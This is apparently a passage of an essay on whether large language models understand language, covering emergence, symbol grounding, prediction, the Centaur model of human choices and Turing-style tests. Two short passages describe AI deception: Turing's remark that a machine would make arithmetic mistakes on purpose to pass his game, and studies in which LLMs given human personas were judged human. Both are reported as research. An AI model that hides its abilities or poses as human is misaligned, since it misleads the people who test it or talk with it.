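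All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates some jumps in performance and creates others, but some abilities do appear abruptly in individual models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of scoring or prompt, whether it remains when easy and hard questions are considered separately, and whether a mechanism explains it. Performance remains hard to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that scores often follow simple trends in controlled conditions but frequently depart from them in realistic ones.

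None of this shows whether a model understands anything. One child may learn long division in an afternoon and another over a month, and both may understand it equally well.

### Looking for emergence inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues think that AI researchers have been arguing about the wrong thing. In their view, a sudden or surprising ability isn't emergent unless the network has reorganised itself in a way that allows a simpler description. That description has to explain the ability without going through the individual weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when something is emergent:

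1. Scaling: adding more components leads to a new organisation that one can describe simply.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
3. Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent many things.
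5. Generalisation: what the system acquires for one task helps it with different ones.

They also distinguish two sources of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, found in physics and chemistry, complicated behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. For example, squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do this. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, whose complicated behaviour comes from a complicated environment. An LLM's training adjusts every weight separately, using text that already contains an enormous amount of knowledge.

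Impressive behaviour is weaker evidence of emergence in a knowledge-in system. A phrasebook with a million entries could be used to translate many sentences, but people put each entry there, and no short description of the book could replace it. An LLM might be like the phrasebook, or it might have learned something closer to the rules of grammar. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues accepted that some evidence points to compact internal models, for example in a network trained on the board game Othello, but they considered it incomplete.

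This standard is demanding but useful, because researchers can test it. Berti and colleagues ask whether a small set of internal variables tracks an ability, whether changing those variables changes the behaviour, and whether one can then ignore the weights. Baherwani and colleagues' experiment does well on the second question. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei listed as emergent have not been tested this way.

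### Is less more?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a truly emergent capability isn't intelligence. A calculator has many efficient procedures, but unlike a mathematician, it can't draw an analogy between two of them or modify one to do something new. On this view, intelligence is doing "more with less", or solving many problems with a few compact ideas and little effort. Their main example is the inverse square law. If you double your distance from a source, the effect falls to a quarter, and physicists have applied this one idea to gravity, electric forces and sound. They conclude that LLMs show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence is unproven.

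The results of 2026 are a severe test of this conclusion. Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games, usually in fewer moves than a typical successful player needed. Krakauer and colleagues had worried that apparent abilities might rest on memorised examples, but no training text contained that counterexample, and even a vast collection of calculators would include none for a newly invented game. It is now hard to believe that the best models have only a large stock of separate skills.

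Krakauer and colleagues could best reply that these are still results, and they asked how a system gets its results. They point out that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that does the same job. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read, and its score counted its moves but not the computing between them. A proof checker accepts a correct proof even if its author found it by trying a million shallow ideas instead of having one deep one.

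But their "less" combines using few ideas with using little energy. Energy seems irrelevant, since a mathematician who needed twice as much food to prove the same theorems would be no less intelligent. Using few ideas matters more because compact ideas are the ones that carry over to new problems. The success of current models on new problems is some evidence that they have such ideas, but only research on the models' inner workings can show how compact those ideas are.

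Krakauer and colleagues also make an argument about learning from words. In an experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between symbols by trial and error, and both developed a similar pattern of activity across many neurons. People could also develop this pattern within minutes after someone explained the task. In 2025, nobody had shown that an instruction could reorganise an LLM in this way. An LLM can follow a new rule as soon as a user types it, with no change to its weights. The unchanged weights aren't a decisive difference from the human case, because the experiment measured patterns of activity, which correspond more closely to an LLM's changing vectors than to its weights. Experiments would have to show whether those vectors form a comparable pattern.

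In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects that most human thinking would fail the same standard. In a well-known experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim weak rays from several directions. In one version where nobody told them the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found it.

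Human expertise transfers poorly to unfamiliar situations. Chess masters remember positions from real games very well, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to changed rules. Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly a large store of specialised patterns, or "more with more". He argues that if we call this intelligent, we should also accept as intelligent a machine made of millions of separate specialists, which he calls an "archipelago of experts".

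Kilov is right that intelligent people don't usually reason from a few general principles. But in one experiment, nearly everyone solved the tumour problem when told to use the story, so people can often apply an idea to a new problem even if they don't notice by themselves that it's relevant. A person can also become an expert in a subject that didn't exist when they were born. A fixed set of specialists, however large, couldn't do that unless something in it could create new specialists. So Kilov's evidence lowers the standard for a single intelligent act more than for general intelligence.

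### Does emergence mean that a machine can leave out the brain's details?

Brain modellers don't know which biological details matter, but emergence in the complex-systems sense suggests they might need fewer of them. If a few higher-level variables predict what a brain will do next, and knowing about its molecules or even single neurons doesn't improve the prediction, then a machine that reproduced those variables and the rules connecting them would behave in the same way. It could leave out the rest, as a model of water in a pipe leaves out the molecules. This is the hope behind Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of scale separation.

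There is some reason to think brains have such variables, since we predict each other's behaviour from beliefs and desires without knowing any neuroscience. If a friend wants bread and believes the bakery closes at five, we expect her to go before then. Krakauer and colleagues regard this everyday psychology as a successful higher-level theory. But it is far too vague to build a mind from, because we can't use it to work out how our friend would solve a geometry problem she had never seen.

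Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, distinguish two kinds of compression that bear on how closely a machine would have to copy the brain. In one, a system's higher-level state predicts its own future better than the individual parts do. In the other, systems whose parts have different settings end up with the same higher-level state. Brains seem to show the second kind, since different circuits can perform the same function, and the overall pattern of activity that represents something can stay stable while the behaviour of individual neurons drifts.

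Rajpal and Goodman measured both in an artificial network. It had 500 units with fixed random connections, followed by a layer of ten that learned to predict a changing signal. They trained versions with 100 different settings, θ, and asked how much one could tell about a version's settings from what it had learned. Slightly simplified, their measure is

Λ = 1 − I(θ; learned layer) / I(θ; 500 units)

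where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. If Λ is 1, the learned layer reveals nothing about the settings. During training Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, so networks that differed in detail came to represent the signal in nearly equivalent ways. Their measure of the other kind of compression rose later, and only when there was a real pattern to learn. It stayed negative throughout, though, so it never reached the level that would have established emergence. They attribute this to a tendency of the measure to count shared information more than once in large networks.

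The settings varied by at most 30% from values that worked well. A part can be essential even if its exact amount isn't, like yeast in bread. Brains work with many combinations of ion channels, so a model needn't copy one person's exact values, but this doesn't show that it can omit ion channels.

The argument for lower fidelity also assumes that the higher-level variables still predict the brain's behaviour accurately as it learns. If changes in proteins alter how a synapse responds next week, a description that leaves out proteins may work well for predicting the next second but become inaccurate over a month. The argument also assumes that understanding depends on higher-level organisation, which Searle would deny.

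Krakauer and colleagues' own distinction shows where the comparison with fluids is weakest. Water molecules are all alike, so averaging over them loses very little. The brain is a knowledge-in system, and experience has adjusted its synapses individually. Averaging over them might erase what the person has learned, just as averaging the charge across a memory chip would erase the program stored there. A description of the chip can leave out the electrons, but it must keep every 0 and 1. A simplified brain may likewise have to keep very many variables, and nobody has yet found a set that predicts how a person will reason about something new.

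## Can understanding be learned from text and records of human behaviour?

LLM developers trained their models on what people had written instead of modelling a brain, so they never had to decide which of the brain's variables to keep. Other researchers have since trained models on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Some critics doubt that understanding can come from such records because they leave out the things that words are about. Others think a model could learn to produce the same words and choices as people without any of the thinking that went into them.

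### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about. *Agentic Large Language Models* retells his example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads only to more Chinese words.

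The argument behind the example goes roughly like this:

1. Inside a purely symbolic system, symbols connect only to other symbols.
2. These connections can give a symbol meaning for the system only if some of the other symbols already mean something to it.
3. Therefore, no symbol means anything to the system itself, although people outside can interpret what it prints.

Harnad was less pessimistic than Searle, whose Chinese room inspired him. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument was only about symbolic AI, in which programs follow rules for handling symbols, while Searle's also covers neural networks. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, he wanted a system to start by learning, through its senses, to tell things apart and sort them into categories, which would ground a basic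 set of words. It could then combine those words to build the rest of the language. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes will recognise the first zebra she sees if she has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

*Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad's dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. Because words can be grounded indirectly, Harnad doesn't require direct experience of everything we talk about. People born blind learn a good deal about colour from conversation, such as that orange is closer to red than to blue. But they have other senses to ground the rest of their vocabulary, while an LLM trained only on text has no directly grounded words to start from.

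An LLM's training text does offer much more than a dictionary, since it shows common words in use in millions of sentences. Patterns of use can reveal a lot. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script found on clay tablets from ancient Crete and Greece, without any translated text to work from. He worked out which signs were used in similar ways, but he also had to guess that some words were the names of Cretan towns, and the language turned out to be an early form of Greek, which he knew. He could not have learned what the tablets were about from the patterns alone.

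### An octopus on the line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's reasoning to language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it can't give useful advice because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

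Bender and Koller's argument can be put as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text encounters the words but nothing outside them.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two kinds of thing by studying only one of them.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however large it is.

The bear is no longer a good test of this argument. A current LLM will give sensible advice about bears, but it has read far more than two islanders' messages, including accounts by people who have met bears. So Bender and Koller could say the model is repeating what those people understood. The third premise matters more, and it is too strong as stated.

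Suppose someone finds a table of the straight-line distances between 50 towns, with a letter in place of each town's name. From the table alone she can draw an accurate map, except that she won't know which way is north or whether she has drawn a mirror image. But she can't learn from the table that town K is Leeds. Similarly, a model might learn a great deal from text about how things relate to each other without connecting any of it to the things themselves.

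### Do words need a direct link to the world?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen or touched justice, a quark or a prime number, and we understand these ideas mainly through their connections with other ideas. A model can learn those connections from text.

An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives this view some support. They showed GPT-3 a small grid world made of text and a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model then used direction words that weren't in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the world. It failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. A handful of examples couldn't have taught the model how the directions relate to one another, so it must have learned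 that already.

But relations can't provide those first few names. Anyone who thinks meaning consists entirely of relations has to explain why a model's concepts are about our world rather than some other set of things arranged in the same way. This hardly matters in mathematics, where two structures with the same relations are usually interchangeable. It matters more for "bear", and most of all for words like "tickle", whose meaning seems to include how something feels.

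A different reply is that speakers don't each need their own link to what they talk about. Most of us have had no contact with the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community in which people have used his name since he was alive. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that LLMs may be able to refer to things in much the same way, because they learned from that community's writing.

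This could explain how an LLM's word "Peano" refers to Peano. It doesn't explain understanding, because reference requires so little. Someone who overhears the name on a bus can refer to Peano by asking who he was, while knowing nothing about his mathematics. It's also unclear who counts as a member of the community. A photocopier can reproduce Peano's name without referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen need to distinguish an LLM from a photocopier, and the obvious difference is that an LLM uses the name appropriately in new sentences. Whether that is enough to make it a member is close to the original question of whether understanding can be learned from text.

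Unlike the octopus, many models now also learn from images and sound, and some act as well as talk. An AI agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback about its use of the word "delete". Its contact with things like files seems about as direct as ours, since we also know them only through what a computer lets us do with them.

For most other words, the new kinds of input have helped less than one might expect. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models that take in images have had trouble with basic relations such as "left of" and "under", and a study from 2026 found that many such problems persisted. An agent's feedback mostly arrives as more text in its prompt, and it changes the model's weights only if developers later train on records of what the agent did. Nobody seems to have tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents the words involved.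 Searle would add that a camera only supplies more symbols, as he said about the robot. But the same argument would apply to the signals in an optic nerve, so he needs a further reason why those signals can ground a word and a camera's can't.

Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the matter by checking whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. This seems right for questions about structure. For example, text-only models arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people perceive colours. But someone who thinks the word "bear" has meaning only through a causal link with real bears won't be persuaded by any finding about structure.

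### What prediction rewards

Even if words don't need a direct link to the world, a model might learn only the usual patterns in people's sentences. The main argument against this is that predicting sentences well often requires knowing what they are about.

Suppose a training text contains "23 × 47 = 1081". If we treat the answer as a single item, to which the model gives probability P, the training penalty of −log P comes to:

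| What the model can do | P | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell that the answer has four digits | 1/9,000 | 13.1 bits |
| Also tell that it ends in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21 | 1/900 | 9.8 bits |
| Multiply | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

Each step towards real multiplication lowers the model's penalty for wrong predictions, so training pushes it in that direction even though arithmetic was never an explicit goal. Similarly, a mechanic's account of a repair is easier to predict for someone who knows how a thermostat can fail. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, has compared text to a shadow and said that learning to predict it means learning to predict whatever casts the shadow.

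This argument shows what training rewards, but a model may learn something different. If the same sum appeared often enough, a model could memorise the answer and get the same low penalty. Memorising is not enough when the sums keep changing, so the argument is strongest where the training text is varied and shortcuts are rare.

It also implies that a model could learn more than the writers knew. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write a line by picking two primes, say 89 and 97, and multiplying them to get 8,633. To predict the rest of the line from 8,633, a model has to find the factors, which is much harder. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer could still write the line easily, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the primes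 from their product.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of human mistakes. Someone who can predict your errors could play you convincingly on stage without being prone to those errors herself. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if models that learned to do it thought as we do.

Commenters on the essay accepted that training keeps rewarding improvement past human level. Several objected to the comparison between the two tasks, because nothing predicts text perfectly, and predicting it as well as an actual LLM does might be easier than being a person. This is a fair criticism of the claim about difficulty, but Yudkowsky's warning about resemblance doesn't depend on that claim. If a model did come to understand a subject by predicting what people write about it, it might still understand the subject quite differently from the way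 they do.

### Playing a doctor

Since a base model learns from the writing of many people, it can continue a text in almost anyone's style. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. It compares the chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper also uses the pseudonymous writer Janus's idea of the LLM as a "simulator" that can generate any number of characters, or "simulacra". At each point in a conversation, many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

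Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who says she has thought of an object usually has, but a chatbot may only be giving answers that are consistent with each other. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name a violin. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a teapot, provided a teapot also fits all the earlier answers. So the chatbot had not settled on an object. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model could easily avoid this by writing the object down in notes the user doesn't see. Today's reasoning models can do that.

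In the simulator theory, the network simulates a conversation one token at a time. The theory doesn't require the network to contain a working copy of any writer's mind. In the terms used for brain models, this is behavioural simulation, not emulation.

Shanahan and colleagues think it is a mistake to credit the LLM itself with beliefs or goals. A character it plays may appear to have them, but the LLM would just as readily play someone with the opposite ones. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking from an earlier date, not making an honest mistake.

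This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's remarks about itself at face value, but a weaker reason to deny that the model understands medicine when it plays a doctor. An actor with a script can seem like a brilliant doctor without knowing any medicine, because the writer supplied the diagnosis. An improviser who had to diagnose real patients correctly, including unusual ones, would need medical knowledge of their own. Shanahan and colleagues accept something similar when they say that the simulator's capacities are at least the sum of its characters'. But an LLM can also play a doctor who is confidently wrong, so a real doctor who consults it needs to know which kind of character it is playing.

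### How much of a mind is in a diary?

An LLM trained on someone's diary is a good test of how much a model can learn from writing. It would probably make up childhood memories, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a model to fail in new situations generally, because it would have learned the patterns in the text and not the causes that produced them.

A diary also holds far less information than a brain. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 50 years would leave about 9 million words. If we allow 10 bits of information per word, which is generous, the whole diary holds

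9 × 10⁶ words × 10 bits ≈ 9 × 10⁷ bits ≈ 11 megabytes

Sandberg and Bostrom's model of spiking neurons needs about 8,000 terabytes for one brain, roughly 700 million times as much information as the diary holds. Much of that detail may not matter to how the person thinks, but even if only a millionth of it did, a vast number of different brains could have written the same diary. On the same assumptions, 10 trillion words from all kinds of writers would hold about 12 terabytes, still far less than the model needs for one brain.

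This is a strong objection to recovering a particular person from their writing, but a weaker one to learning to understand a subject, because a model doesn't have to work out which brain wrote the text. Suppose a thousand people could each have written the same clear explanation of how a thermostat works. A model couldn't tell from the text which of them wrote it, but they all understand thermostats, and that understanding may be much simpler than any of their brains.

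Someone who had copied the explanation without understanding it could have produced the same text. No finite text can rule this out for certain. But a copyist couldn't deal with a thermostat that fails in a way the text never mentioned, so the relevant evidence is again how a model handles new cases. It was reasonable to predict that a model trained on a single diary would fail in new situations. The same prediction hasn't held in general for models trained on trillions of words and then trained further to solve problems, as Claude's new mathematics shows.

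### Ten million choices

Text is mostly what people say when they have time to think, but psychologists also have records of what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used such records to train a model called Centaur. They collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and turned every experiment into text. A typical transcript contains an explanation of the task, followed by what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won.

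The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta LLM already trained on ordinary text. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to predict the keys people pressed, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. Most of what Centaur has learned about the world, and probably about people, therefore comes from Llama's training text.

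They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments it hadn't been trained on. They scored each model by the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The table converts these averages back into typical probabilities, so a score of 0.44 becomes e^(−0.44) ≈ 64%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama alone | Psychologists' specialised model |
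|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing among three options with unknown payoffs | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

In familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the comparisons. It was also tested on experiments that differed from its training data. One changed the story, replacing spaceships in search of treasure with magic carpets. Another offered exactly three options, while the training data included only choices between two or among more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data, and Centaur was a weak predictor of people's answers.

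Binz and colleagues also let Centaur take part in some experiments by itself, feeding its choices back to it. In a game of choosing between two options, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another test, it correctly predicted 64% of people's choices in economic games but only 35% of an artificial player's. People are also better at predicting other people than artificial players, so Centaur seems to have learned something specific to human behaviour.

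### Is Centaur a model of the mind?

Centaur's developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, says an early draft called it the first true unified model of human cognition. He thinks Centaur leads away from such a theory and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour indicates that a model shares their mental mechanisms.

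Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by taking information away. They chose the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

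Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced. It did so on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. They also report that Centaur did significantly better with the original input than in any altered condition, so it was using the rest of the text to some extent.

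The test with the order to output "J" shows less than it seems to. Centaur is built to predict what a person will do, and the transcript showed a person pressing other keys, so anyone predicting the next key would sensibly conclude that the person wasn't following the order. Removing the instructions isn't decisive either, because one can often work out the rules of a game by watching someone play. The test with only the keys is the most damaging. If a model can beat a psychological theory without information about what the task was, then beating that theory is poor evidence that the model captures how people think about the task.

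Other researchers tested whether Centaur has human limitations. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, which no person could do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking, and that even if it behaved like us in such tests, successfully predicting human behaviour would not explain it.

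The digit-recall result is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. But a model can fail as a copy of the human mind and still understand, just as a mechanic who could remember 256 digits wouldn't understand engines any less. Centaur's success doesn't show understanding either, since much of what it predicts is habit and error.

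### A proof that learning can't work?

Centaur's critics think it didn't learn human cognition from human behaviour. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues went much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offering a proof that nobody can build a human-like system by training it on data in any practical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method she likes. She has to produce a program, A, no longer than some fixed length. The program doesn't have to be good. It only has to behave as a person might noticeably more often than random guessing would:

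P(A's behaviour is human-like) ≥ (number of human-like behaviours) / (number of possible behaviours) + ε

If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε.

The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method could always find such a program quickly, if one exists.
2. Consider a puzzle about a set of examples. Either some short program fits them perfectly, or no short program does better than chance, and the task is to tell which.
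3. The method would solve the puzzle. Run it, then try the resulting program on new examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect one exists, and if not, none does.
4. But the puzzle is NP-hard. This means that a fast way of solving it would also give fast ways of solving a huge family of problems for which nobody has ever found one.
5. So, unless all those problems are much easier than computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

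Faster computers wouldn't help much. If each extra detail in a situation doubled the time needed, 300 details would take about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future can be no more than decoys, which look like human cognition without being it. They don't conclude that the mind isn't a computation.

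Michael Guerzhoy argued in a reply the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no method works quickly for every possible set of situations and behaviours, including sets whose pattern is as well hidden as a message in a strong code. Human behaviour is only one such set, and it may be much easier to learn. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is also NP-hard in general, but it's trivial if all the towns lie along one road.

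He sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. It would also have to account for a learning method's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, because a method that fails on most sets of examples may do well on the kind that suits its biases.

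Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, because none of the steps uses any fact about people. One could replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for photographs", and the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to label photographs better than chance, which machines have done for years. A defender could correctly answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases, but then the theorem gives no reason to expect that machines can or can't learn it. Children learn to behave like people from the examples around them, although they start with brains that evolution has suited to the task. Researchers have to test the models they train to find out whether an LLM's design and training suit it to the task well enough.

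## Can behaviour alone show that a machine understands?

Most tests of an LLM assess only what it writes. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the most famous test of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and suggested asking instead how well a machine could do in a game.

### The imitation game

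Turing's game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator in another room, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

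Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the test itself, though people sometimes treat the figure as the pass mark.

Turing thought that passing his imitation game would be good evidence of thinking, but that failing wouldn't show that a machine can't think. A man who pretended to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way too unlike ours to pass. A machine can also do better in the game by hiding what it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gives a total that is 100 too low. Turing later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on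 purpose.

Turing also compared the game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His examiner asks the author of a sonnet why it says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the author answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so a student can't prepare for them all.

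### Passing as human

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators chat with a person and an AI system simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judge which was the person. In the main experiments, 284 people played 1,023 games. The researchers instructed some of the models to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for key words such as "father" and answers with stock phrases. Another 205 people later played 15-minute games.

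| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

If interrogators couldn't tell a system from a person, they would judge it to be the human about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with a persona significantly more often than that, so it seemed more human than the people did. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't guessing.

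The results show that some LLMs can pass for a person in a short conversation with a stranger, but they are poor evidence of understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can answer questions on thousands of subjects and ELIZA can't answer any. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score but added nothing to its knowledge of subjects like medicine or engines. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they were usually right.

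Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it. They deny that the models passed only by superficial tricks, because a model has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. Their argument is a fair defence of the models' social skill, but it isn't evidence that the models would do well in Turing's oral exam.

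Results also depend on the judges. *Who are you?* describes a simpler game in which players chatted with one partner at a time for two minutes. Over 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by an LLM. People found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was better than people at telling them apart.

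So a machine's writing may differ from a person's even when people can't tell them apart. But a difference in punctuation doesn't show whether GPT-5 understood the story. A doctor who consults a model about a rare disease doesn't need it to sound like a colleague. She would learn more by questioning it the way Turing's examiner questions the poet.

### A machine with every reply in a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that even a perfect conversation wouldn't prove intelligence. He imagined programmers writing down every possible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour, in which the machine's side makes sense. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It repeats this until time runs out.

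Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in McDermott, 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*). All the intelligence in its replies came from its programmers. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, though he doesn't think the processing has to be like ours. If we met Martians who made films we enjoyed and contributed to our journals, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

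We can work out how big the table would be. An LLM might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and 500 tokens make a short conversation. The number of possible conversations is

50,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(500 × 4.699) ≈ 10^2,349

After only 18 tokens, the number of possible conversations exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. The table could be smaller, because it needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. If the interrogator writes half the tokens, this leaves about 10^1,175 entries. The programmers couldn't save space by leaving out nonsense, since an interrogator may type it. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did, and they were among the most accurate.

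No real system, then, can work like Block's machine. An LLM with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so it must produce most of its replies by a method that needs far less storage than a table. The behavioural test can therefore still provide practical evidence. McDermott reports a similar defence by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They say Turing meant his claim, that a machine thinks if it does well in the game, to apply only to the actual world, where no such table could exist.

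Block's machine is a problem for the idea that understanding is nothing more than the right behaviour, even if nobody could build it. Course notes on Podchaser quote his reply that the machine only has to be logically possible, not feasible, which is enough for an argument about what understanding is. Chen and colleagues' LOOK-UP program failed on any falling time missing from its table, but Block's table is complete. Someone who defines understanding as an ability must either accept that the complete table understands or add a condition about how it produces its replies.

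McDermott would resist Block's conclusion. Suppose someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, then used an automatic procedure to turn it into a table of all its replies. He argues that anyone who credits the program with intelligence should credit the table too, because the table is just a faster version of the program. This is hard to accept, because a book of worked solutions contains the results of a mathematician's thinking without doing any thinking itself.

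McDermott's more useful point is that the table works only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the interrogators can't compare notes. It contains no replies for use after the time limit, and it would give the same reply to any two people who typed the same words. So better behavioural tests could expose even this machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

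The size of the table doesn't rule out shortcuts that take up almost no memory. BERT, an early language model, for example, did well on a test of whether one sentence supports another. But Trott explains in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* that certain words in the questions gave away the answers, and that when researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

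### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use "keystone" for a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept.

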